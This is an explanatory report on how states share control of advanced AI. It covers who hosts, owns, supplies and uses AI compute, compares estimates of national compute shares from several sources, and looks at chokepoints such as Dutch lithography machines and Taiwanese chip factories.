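# How compute, deployment and economic leverage over advanced AI are distributed among states

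## What does it take for a state to control advanced AI?

In current government debates, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means the large general-purpose models built by companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, together with the machinery that produces and runs them. No country has all of that machinery. Factories in Taiwan use Dutch machines to print American circuit designs onto silicon, the resulting chips are combined with Korean memory, and the finished processors go to data centres from Virginia to Malaysia. A state can be strong in one part of this business and powerless in another, so who controls AI depends on which part one means and what counts as control.

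To train a model, a developer has thousands of processors work through a vast body of text, images and computer code and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough processors can run the model. Running a trained model for users is called inference. Training a model is a large one-time expense, while inference costs money for every answer for as long as the service has customers. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, which they can withdraw. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, and after that nobody can revoke access to it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives this as one reason such models appeal to businesses.

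AI chips are processors that do many thousands of a model's multiplications at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. Compute means the computing capacity available to train and run models. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* includes in its definition the software that runs the chips, which are of little use without it.

### From the chip machine to the user

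Factories make advanced chips by using light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines for the finest patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan runs the factories that make most AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, mainly from South Korea, is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software for them, but owns no chip factory. The chips are installed in servers in a data centre, which provides electricity, cooling and network links. Its operator may be a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computing capacity on the largest scale) or a small local firm. Developers train their models there and build services on them for users in offices, ministries and armies.

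Rhodium Group, a research firm, extends the chain at both ends. Its eight layers start with raw materials and electricity and continue through telecom networks to phones, drones and industrial robots. The United States looks dominant if only chips, clouds and models are counted, but the added layers include materials and devices, where China is strong. Rhodium says that even the American lead in advanced chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on upstream suppliers that have no substitute. It judges China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers. Rhodium is arguing for an industrial coalition of US allies, and including more layers helps its argument, but American chip companies do depend on Asian and European suppliers.

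Three capacities matter along this chain. Compute determines which models a country's developers can train and how many users they can serve. Deployment is the use of AI models in an economy, a government or an armed force, and a country can deploy AI widely while renting all the chips it uses. Economic leverage is the ability to change another actor's behaviour by threatening a loss that would hurt that actor more than the one making the threat. A chip supplier that earns half its income from one customer can threaten to stop deliveries, but the customer has little reason to give way if stopping them would ruin the supplier too.

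CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that states may seek independence in some layers and accept foreign providers in others, and that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than independence. For example, a health ministry that wants a working system next year will probably buy a foreign one.

### Four forms of control

Much of the confusion about "sovereign AI" comes from failing to distinguish between owning an asset, hosting it, commanding its owner, and denying others access to it.

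Whoever owns chips or weights decides from day to day who uses them and for what. The owners are mostly companies, so a government that wants something done usually has to go through them. Hosting lets a government inspect the building, tax it or cut its electricity, but doesn't give it a right to use the chips inside. Command is the power to give the owner a legal order, which may extend to things the owner holds abroad. Denial is the power to keep an asset from someone else, and a state can have this power without having the asset. For example, the Netherlands can delay a chip factory on another continent by refusing an export licence for a machine the factory needs.

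*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, measures part of this control using the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. These roughly measure hosting, command and exposure to denial, respectively. The paper's census found public-cloud AI compute in 33 countries, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted compute from domestically owned providers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The census covers nine large cloud companies, so it leaves out smaller national clouds and may understate some countries' positions.

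### Whose law reaches a data centre

International law gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) describes data-centre operators as "jurisdictional hooks" because a government may have authority over the firm that runs a data centre abroad even if it has none over the building.

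The US CLOUD Act of 2018, the standard example, obliges a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire et al., 2020) explains that the provider's control over the data replaces their location as the test. A valid American order can therefore cover files that an American cloud company stores in Frankfurt. This provision does not empower Washington to make a provider disconnect a customer or surrender computing time, which requires other law, such as export controls.

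China's equivalent laws are worded more broadly. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, which the agencies may carry out at home and abroad. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by DigiChina, requires organisations to cooperate when the security authorities need data, and creates liability for handling data abroad in ways that harm China's national security. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or police without official approval, with fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases. An American provider with a server in Shanghai could thus face a US order to disclose data that Chinese law forbids it to hand over. Beijing went further in April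 2026 with regulations that set up a formal procedure for countering foreign claims of jurisdiction it considers improper, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026). The regulations also expressly affirm China's own jurisdiction abroad for the first time, according to CTILS's legal commentary *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026).

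A company's nationality can be open to dispute. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it in December 2025. In April 2026 China ordered the two companies to unwind the deal, which was worth around $2 billion according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The law firm O’Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a specific legal entity. It concludes that being based abroad will not protect a company whose founders, core technology or research remain tied to mainland China.

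A state's law may reach data centres that its companies operate abroad as well as those on its territory. Richardson and colleagues used public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, and 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. Confirmed domestic operators had 11 per cent of the total value. Using Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54 per cent of world capacity is in the United States, they calculated the potential reach of American law as 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent.

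That number is uncertain. It uses dollars as a proxy for computing power, and Synergy's estimate covers hyperscale data centres in general, not AI chips. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, which probably inflates the American share. But the operators behind 36 per cent of the investment value could not be identified, and some of them may well be American. The data are also two years old. Most importantly, a legal claim is weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues stress that what a government gets from its claim depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments, which may have claims on the same data centre.

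### Building needs every input, blocking needs one

A developer needs chips, memory, electricity, buildings, data and skilled people at the same time, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists write such a process as a minimum. If one unit of AI capacity takes a₁ units of chips, a₂ units of electricity and so on, and a country has x₁, x₂ and so on available, then its output is

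Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Doubling the electricity does not raise Y while chips are the smallest term. An opponent who wants Y to fall needs to push only one term down far enough, and can choose whichever is easiest to reach. Clancy and Naugle (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Sovereignty*, using a diagram of causes and feedbacks. In their model, growth stalls when any input runs short, and a rival looks for an input to degrade by economic pressure or by force, as when Iran targeted data centres with drones. The model is qualitative and has no estimated parameters, so it clarifies the logic but cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

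Suppose, for illustration, that a country building advanced AI has a 95 per cent chance of keeping each of eight inputs through a crisis. If the risks are independent, its chance of keeping all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent.

The formula exaggerates the blocker's power. Most inputs have substitutes, though worse ones. A country without the best chips can connect a larger number of weaker chips, though this uses more electricity. Refusing to sell chips stops only future deliveries, so the customer keeps the chips it already has. The blocker also needs a chokepoint, meaning a supplier that customers cannot replace in time, and must accept lost sales. A state that could halt everyone else's AI might still have no frontier model of its own.

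### An illustration: one data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Singaporean firm owns and runs a data centre in Malaysia, full of chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made on Dutch machines. A Chinese developer rents the chips, trains a model on them and serves customers in Brazil. This pattern is familiar. In early 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel, speaking in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, described Malaysia as adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, a lot of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

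| Who | Can start | Can use | Can inspect | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian government | The site, through permits and grid power | Chips, as a paying customer | Building, chip imports, power use | The whole site, at once |
| Singaporean government | Nothing on the site | Chips, as a paying customer | The owner's records | The lease, through legal orders to the owner |
| US government | Chip shipments, through licences | Nothing by right | Customer records that licensing rules require | New chips; the lease, through licensing rules |
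| Taiwanese government | Chip exports | Nothing by right | Exporters' records | Future chips |
| Dutch government | Machine exports | Nothing by right | Exporters' records | Future machines, and so later chips |
| Chinese government | Nothing on the site | The model, through the developer | The developer's data | The lease, through orders to the developer |
| Brazilian government | Nothing on the site | The service, as a customer | What Brazilian law makes the developer disclose | The service in Brazil |
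| Singaporean owner | The lease | Any chips it has not rented out | Hardware, power draw, network traffic | The tenant's access, at once |
| US chip designer | Chip sales | Nothing on the site | Its buyers' identity | Future chips and software support |
| Taiwanese chipmaker | The next batch of chips | Nothing on the site | Its own orders | Future chips |
| Dutch machine maker | Machine sales | Nothing on the site | Its own machines | Future machines and servicing |
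| Chinese developer | Training runs and the service | The rented chips; the model anywhere | Its model and users' queries | Its own service |
| Brazilian customers | Nothing | The service, while it lasts | The answers they receive | Their own use |

States have some real power to inspect AI hardware. Malaysian officials promised Washington closer scrutiny of chip imports in 2025, and Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

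The American powers are the least obvious, since no American company owns or runs anything on the site. The CLOUD Act gives Washington little power here unless the Singaporean owner does enough business in the United States to come under its courts. Washington's legal reach comes instead from its export rules on chips. Since 19 November 2026, these have required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a company headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can fall under the rule if their use changes. Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Malaysia need a licence too, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes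 an exemption for recipients with US headquarters. An American owner could therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than the Singaporean one, but it would still need a licence to supply the Chinese tenant, and its customers' data would clearly fall under the CLOUD Act.

No one in the table can start the project alone. Four governments (Malaysia, Singapore, the United States and China) have some means of ending the lease, as do the owner and the tenant. Anyone who wants to keep the model out of Chinese hands would have to act before the training run ends, because afterwards the developer can copy the weights to servers in China, where a Malaysian power cut or an American licence refusal would not affect them. The November rule also removed an earlier US control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If the lease ended after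 training, the developer would lose the chips that serve its Brazilian customers, at least until it rented others. If it had published the weights, Brazilian firms with their own chips could keep running the model.

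## How is a country's share of AI compute measured, and what do the measures show?

Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell or run, so every figure for a country's share of the world's AI compute is an estimate. The better public estimates put between two-thirds and three-quarters of it in the United States. Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because some count chips located in China, some count chips owned by Chinese companies, and some also include chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Nearly all of these estimates come from one research institute, Epoch AI, and several use the same sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

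### A common unit for different chips

Counting chips one by one is little use when some are several times as fast as others. Epoch therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor. For n₁ chips of one type, n₂ of another and so on, the stock is

C = n₁ × (r₁ / r_H100) + n₂ × (r₂ / r_H100) + …

Here r is the largest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform in a second, according to its specification. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. The H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion of these a second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as nearly 0.8, based on the specifications used in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*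 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

A chip runs at peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy. Much of the time they are idle because data hasn't yet arrived from memory or from other chips. These delays slow inference heavily, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new fragment of an answer. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, and applied it to agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps. The world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100-equivalents therefore overstate how much computation a chip does in practice, and they can also understate how much better the newest chips are at a particular job.

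The overstatement distorts comparisons between countries only if it is uneven, and it probably is. Chinese chips deliver less of their rated speed because their software is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If chips in China did half as much useful work per rated operation as chips elsewhere, a 10 per cent share in H100-equivalents would be about 5 per cent of the useful work (0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05)). The correction is likely to be smaller, since many of the chips in China are Nvidia's.

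### Chip sales inferred from company accounts

Most chip designers don't publish how many chips they sell, but they do publish revenue, which can be divided by price to estimate the number. AMD, for instance, reported more than $5 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2024. Its main AI product that year, the MI300X, sold for about $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only MI300Xs, $5 billion would mean between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. In a more careful version of this estimate, You and colleagues split each quarter's revenue among several products, then repeat the calculation with many different assumptions about prices and product mix, which gives them a range as well as a middle estimate.

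Epoch AI checks its revenue model against Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Amazon provides much less information. You et al. start from two data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, which they expected to hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million.

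Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combined the vendors' totals and estimated the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to 8 January 2026.

A sales total doesn't show where the chips went. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may take months more to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch's total counts only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

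### Chip ownership

Epoch AI divides these sales among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. It estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world stock of about 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, or about a million H100-equivalents, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

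This Chinese figure is low partly because it excludes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, which Epoch AI attributes to the cloud companies that own them. It also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and adding them would raise China's share to about 8 per cent.

Epoch assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to an "Other" category, which it doesn't break down by nationality. The 71 per cent is therefore a minimum for American ownership, because it excludes smaller American cloud firms.

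### Customs records

Customs declarations record the country that goods entered, regardless of who bought them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, draws on these declarations and reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate also includes domestic production, which customs data miss because a chip made in China for a Chinese data centre never crosses a border.

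Customs data probably give the best single estimate of where the chips are. They don't depend on tracing each chip to a named company or on data centres being announced. But a customs entry gives only a category of goods and a value in money, so converting it into computing power takes assumptions about what was shipped. Goods also move on after they arrive, and the importing and exporting countries' records may not match. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records alone would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

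### Lists of known clusters

A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together at one site. Epoch AI has listed 728 clusters, using company announcements and press reports. It bases its national shares on the 417 for which it knows the country, the speed and the date when the cluster first ran. In May 2025 the United States had 74.5 per cent of the listed capacity, China 14.1, the European Union 4.8, Norway 1.8 and Japan 1.4.

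The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its coverage varies by chip. It includes 20 to 37 per cent of all H100s, but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ from its listed share by five percentage points or more, a margin larger than Norway's entire listed share.

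Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese clusters on Epoch's list as a lower bound. This must be right for the amount of Chinese compute, but it doesn't follow that the list understates China's *share*. Epoch thinks its list captures about 20 per cent of Chinese compute and about 15 per cent of what the major American companies have. On the list, China has 0.19 times as much compute as the United States. Correcting for the difference in coverage gives 0.19 × 15/20, or about 0.14, which matches the customs estimate (10 to 72). The coverage rates are too rough for the match to prove much, but it suggests that the list slightly overstates China's compute relative to that of the United States.

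Researchers outside Epoch, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compiled a separate inventory. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) started from 9,946 data centres of all kinds. They trained a statistical model on sites with public evidence of AI hardware or workloads, and used it to find similar sites by their power supply, cooling and density of equipment. In 2024 the United States had 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts they identified, or 67 per cent. China and South Korea together used about 13 per cent of the electricity.

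Xie and colleagues measured power, so a megawatt of old chips counts as much as a megawatt of new ones. Their inventory leaves sites with little public evidence of AI use unclassified, which probably lowers the shares of countries where operators disclose least. Still, they used a different unit from Epoch's and also found about two-thirds of the total in the United States, so the American lead is unlikely to be just a result of Epoch's methods.

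### Satellite images

Researchers can check a company's claims about large sites against overhead images. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what these images can and cannot settle.

Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. An image from June 2025 shows coloured streaks on the fans of one building's cooling towers, a sign that the blades were turning, so Epoch AI counted the building as operating. It added a second building in May 2026, when fans were moving and cars were parked out front, and a third in August. Epoch also used the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers in the three buildings can use, since nearly all of it turns into heat, and arrived at 170 megawatts. It then estimated which chips Huawei installed (the Ascend 910B and 910C) and allowed for a report that only about 76 per cent of the rack space in the area is occupied.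 *Huawei Horinger* puts the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $6.4 billion. That capacity is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about 0.4 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

The weak step is converting megawatts to chips. On Epoch's cluster list, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents and need about 240 megawatts. With the same chips, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 177,000 H100-equivalents, more than double the estimate. Epoch has good reasons to expect Huawei's own chips at a Huawei site, but it can't see which chips are inside. It also can't tell from turning fans how hard the chips are working or for whom. The method suits only big, distinctive buildings, and as of early 2026 the sites in Epoch's data-centre survey held a minority of the world's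 AI compute.

### The Oxford census of cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries into three groups, using cloud companies' published lists of the regions where they run data centres and the chips customers can rent there. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public-cloud AI compute.

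The classification shows which governments have AI compute on their territory to regulate. A Compute North government could attach conditions to the training of a model within its borders, while one in the Compute South would have more say over how finished models run. The classification doesn't give national shares, because it depends on the kind of chip a region offers, not the number of chips. A country with one modest region of training-grade chips belongs to the Compute North along with the United States. The census also omits chips that companies keep for their own use. Meta owns one of the world's largest stocks but has no cloud business, so none of its chips are counted.

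### Location, owner, vendor and user

The measures disagree partly because a single data centre can count towards four countries. In the earlier Malaysian example, the compute is Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership, American by vendor and Chinese by use.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: location, ownership and vendor. The American share is large at every level, but China's is smaller when measured by ownership than by location, and smallest by vendor.

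| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of AI sites, by location | 2024 | 67% | Under 13% (of electricity) | Xie and colleagues |
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% | Epoch AI |
| Chips since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips, by owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips, by vendor | End of 2025 | About 96% | About 4% | Calculated from Epoch AI's data |

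The vendor row divides Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, which You et al. estimate at about 710,000 H100-equivalents, by a total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Every other vendor in Epoch's data is American. Including chips from smaller Chinese designers would raise China's share somewhat, but other countries would still get nearly all of their AI chips from American companies.

Use is the hardest of the four to measure, and Epoch's data include no national shares for it, though they do cover the five largest American developers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together they were using about 30 per cent of the world's stock. The uncertainty is considerable (DeepMind's figure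 could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), because Google and Meta don't say how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories and how much to advertising, search or cloud customers.

OpenAI owns very little of this hardware, but it had the use of more compute than all Chinese companies together owned, excluding smuggled chips. Ownership figures don't count this kind of access, for OpenAI or for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. A colleague's independent estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve China's models, was nearly the same. That is 14 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, and it would be a smaller share of a later, larger stock. ChinaTalk is confident of its estimate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly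 because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents.

### How the shares have moved since 2019

Of these sources, only the cluster list reaches back to 2019. Epoch's ownership data and customs estimate both begin in 2022, and the ownership data include Google's TPUs only from 2023. The long-term trend therefore depends on the source with the thinnest coverage, but the direction is clear enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper by Pilz and colleagues behind the cluster list, reports that Britain, Germany and Japan, long among the leading hosts of scientific supercomputers, now have only marginal shares of AI capacity. Most of the growth in AI capacity came from large technology companies, most of them American.

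A country can quickly lose an early lead in AI compute because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest twelve months of sales make up about 60 per cent of the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years about 84 per cent. A country that bought heavily in 2019 and then bought the same amount of computing power every year would now have almost no share. To keep its share constant, it has to buy 2.5 times as much each year as the year before.

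The more recent ownership data show concentration rising further. The five hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years, and the Chinese owners' share fell over the period that Epoch tracks. China's share was 15 per cent in the cluster estimate of May 2025 and 10 per cent in the customs estimate of October 2026, but the two estimates use different methods, and the difference in coverage could account for most of the gap. They therefore do not establish that China's share fell by five points.

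### How concentrated is it?

Economists often describe the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. It is 1 if one holder has everything and 1/N if N holders have equal parts. With the customs-based shares,

0.72² + 0.10² = 0.518 + 0.010 ≈ 0.53.

The remaining 18 per cent hardly affects the index, which would rise only to 0.56 even if a single country had all of it. Since 1/0.53 is about 1.9, compute is about as concentrated as if two countries had half each.

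The United States and China are far from equal holders, since the United States has seven times as much compute. The index is near one half because the US share of 72 per cent contributes 0.52 on its own. China contributes so little that the dispute over its share barely affects the index, which would be 0.52 if China held 5 per cent and 0.54 if it held 14 per cent. The choice of measure has a much larger effect. With the vendor shares, the index is about 0.92, close to a monopoly.

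### A ranking that counted plans as machines

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texan data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different picture. It lists the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, while China is seventh with 400,000. The ranking was widely reported in the press, including in a newspaper article from August 2025, *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

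These totals are impossible. The ten countries on the list add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents, five times what Epoch estimated for the whole world a few months later. The ranking's figures for the Emirates are also inconsistent with each other. TRG credits the country with about 188,000 AI chips, each of which would have to be more than 120 times as fast as an H100 to supply the 23.1 million H100-equivalents listed. Epoch rates Nvidia's GB300, one of the fastest chips on its list, at about 2.5 times as fast.

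TRG names Epoch's cluster list as its main source, so we can trace its figures to that list. Epoch labels each entry "Existing" or "Planned". The planned entries alone add up to the following.

| Country | TRG's total (million H100-equivalents) | Planned entries on Epoch's list (million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | At least 37.7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.2 |
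| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Almost all the compute counted for the top six countries had therefore not yet been built. Twenty million of the Emirati total comes from one entry, the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030. Epoch estimated its capacity from the announced 5 gigawatts of power and called the estimate very rough. Another 20 million, half of the American total, comes from a single Meta campus that Epoch lists as a rumour and rates "Unlikely". TRG also seems to have added together successive phases of the same site, so the Abu Dhabi campus is counted once at its full size and again as the smaller projects within it.

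China ranks low because Epoch's list includes only roughly a fifth of Chinese compute, and many of the planned Chinese systems on it have no stated size. The ranking therefore compared what the Gulf states hope to have by 2030 with a fraction of what China already runs. Federal Reserve staff, using the same data, charted existing and planned clusters separately and left China out of the chart of planned clusters for lack of information. When Epoch counted only clusters in operation, the Emirates fell outside the top five, among the remaining countries that together had 3.5 per cent of the world's listed capacity.

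## Which states can stop others from making AI chips?

The Netherlands hosts very little of the world's AI compute, yet no factory can make the most advanced chips in quantity without Dutch machines. Political scientists call the use of such a position "weaponized interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that as large economic networks grow, a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest, and much of the network's business passes through them. A government with legal authority over a hub can learn what its rivals are doing there, which they call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut a rival off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

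A state can have the power to monitor a network without the power to exclude others from it. In Farrell and Newman's case studies, the United States and its allies could both monitor the messages that banks use to arrange transfers and shut banks out of the messaging network. Washington could also make big internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them exclude another state. The article discusses supply chains only in passing. A chip embargo works more slowly than a ban from the banking network because developers keep the chips they already have.

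Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman criticise, expect such advantages to fade, because dependence usually runs both ways and competitors eventually fill the gaps. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". Much of the disagreement is about the words "contained system", since the advantage lasts only while the others cannot leave.

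### When a supplier gives leverage

A state can coerce another by stopping a supplier only if four conditions hold. The target must be unable to get a substitute in time. The coercing state must have legal authority over the supplier, be able to detect and punish evasion, and be willing to accept the harm the stoppage does to itself.

The words "in time" do a lot of work here. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, a former chief economist of the US CHIPS Program Office and a historian of the chip industry discuss measuring economic security by "time to recovery" instead of self-sufficiency. If a country needs T months to replace an input, has S months of stock, and loses d dollars for each month without it, then

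loss = d × max(0, T − S).

If a country with a year's stock and an 18-month wait for a new supplier is cut off, it loses six months of production. Threatening a cut-off long before imposing it gives the target time to build up its stock and start shortening the wait.

| Input | Leading suppliers | Governments that could order a stop | Weakest point of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands, United States | Older machines can also make AI chips |
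| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (over 90% of the most advanced AI chips) | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan needs its American customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | South Korea, United States | A Chinese maker has begun production |
| Photoresist, advanced grades | Japanese firms (about 90%) | Japan | Buyers look for other sources after a scare |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens (most of the market) | United States | Buyers keep installed copies |
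| Refined rare earths | Chinese firms (about 90%) | China | Third countries can resell |

### Dutch machines

Only ASML makes machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let any go to China. The machines are hard to smuggle because each is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to maintain it. A Chinese prototype reportedly produced extreme ultraviolet light in 2025 but had made no working chips by the end of that year.

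China can still buy many of ASML's older immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. A factory can make AI chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports, according to the ChinaTalk episode *The Lithography Lever*. Its guest, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues for banning these exports. He says China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if imports continue at this rate. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict both the machines and their servicing.

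Brown is probably right that immersion machines are the largest gap in the controls. His forecast is more doubtful because it requires Chinese factories to buy machines, raise their yields and find enough advanced memory.

The cost condition is harder to meet. Chinese buyers took $49.3 billion, or 36 per cent, of the $135.1 billion of chipmaking equipment sold worldwide in 2025, according to Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026), although some of the sellers were Chinese. ASML also builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo on American chip factories would invite an American embargo on ASML.

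### Taiwanese factories and Korean memory

TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity.

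American factories are at best a partial substitute for Taiwan's. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* cites Taiwan's reply that moving 40 per cent of capacity is "impossible". Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that current projects would raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030 but leave the country with only about 10 per cent of world output.

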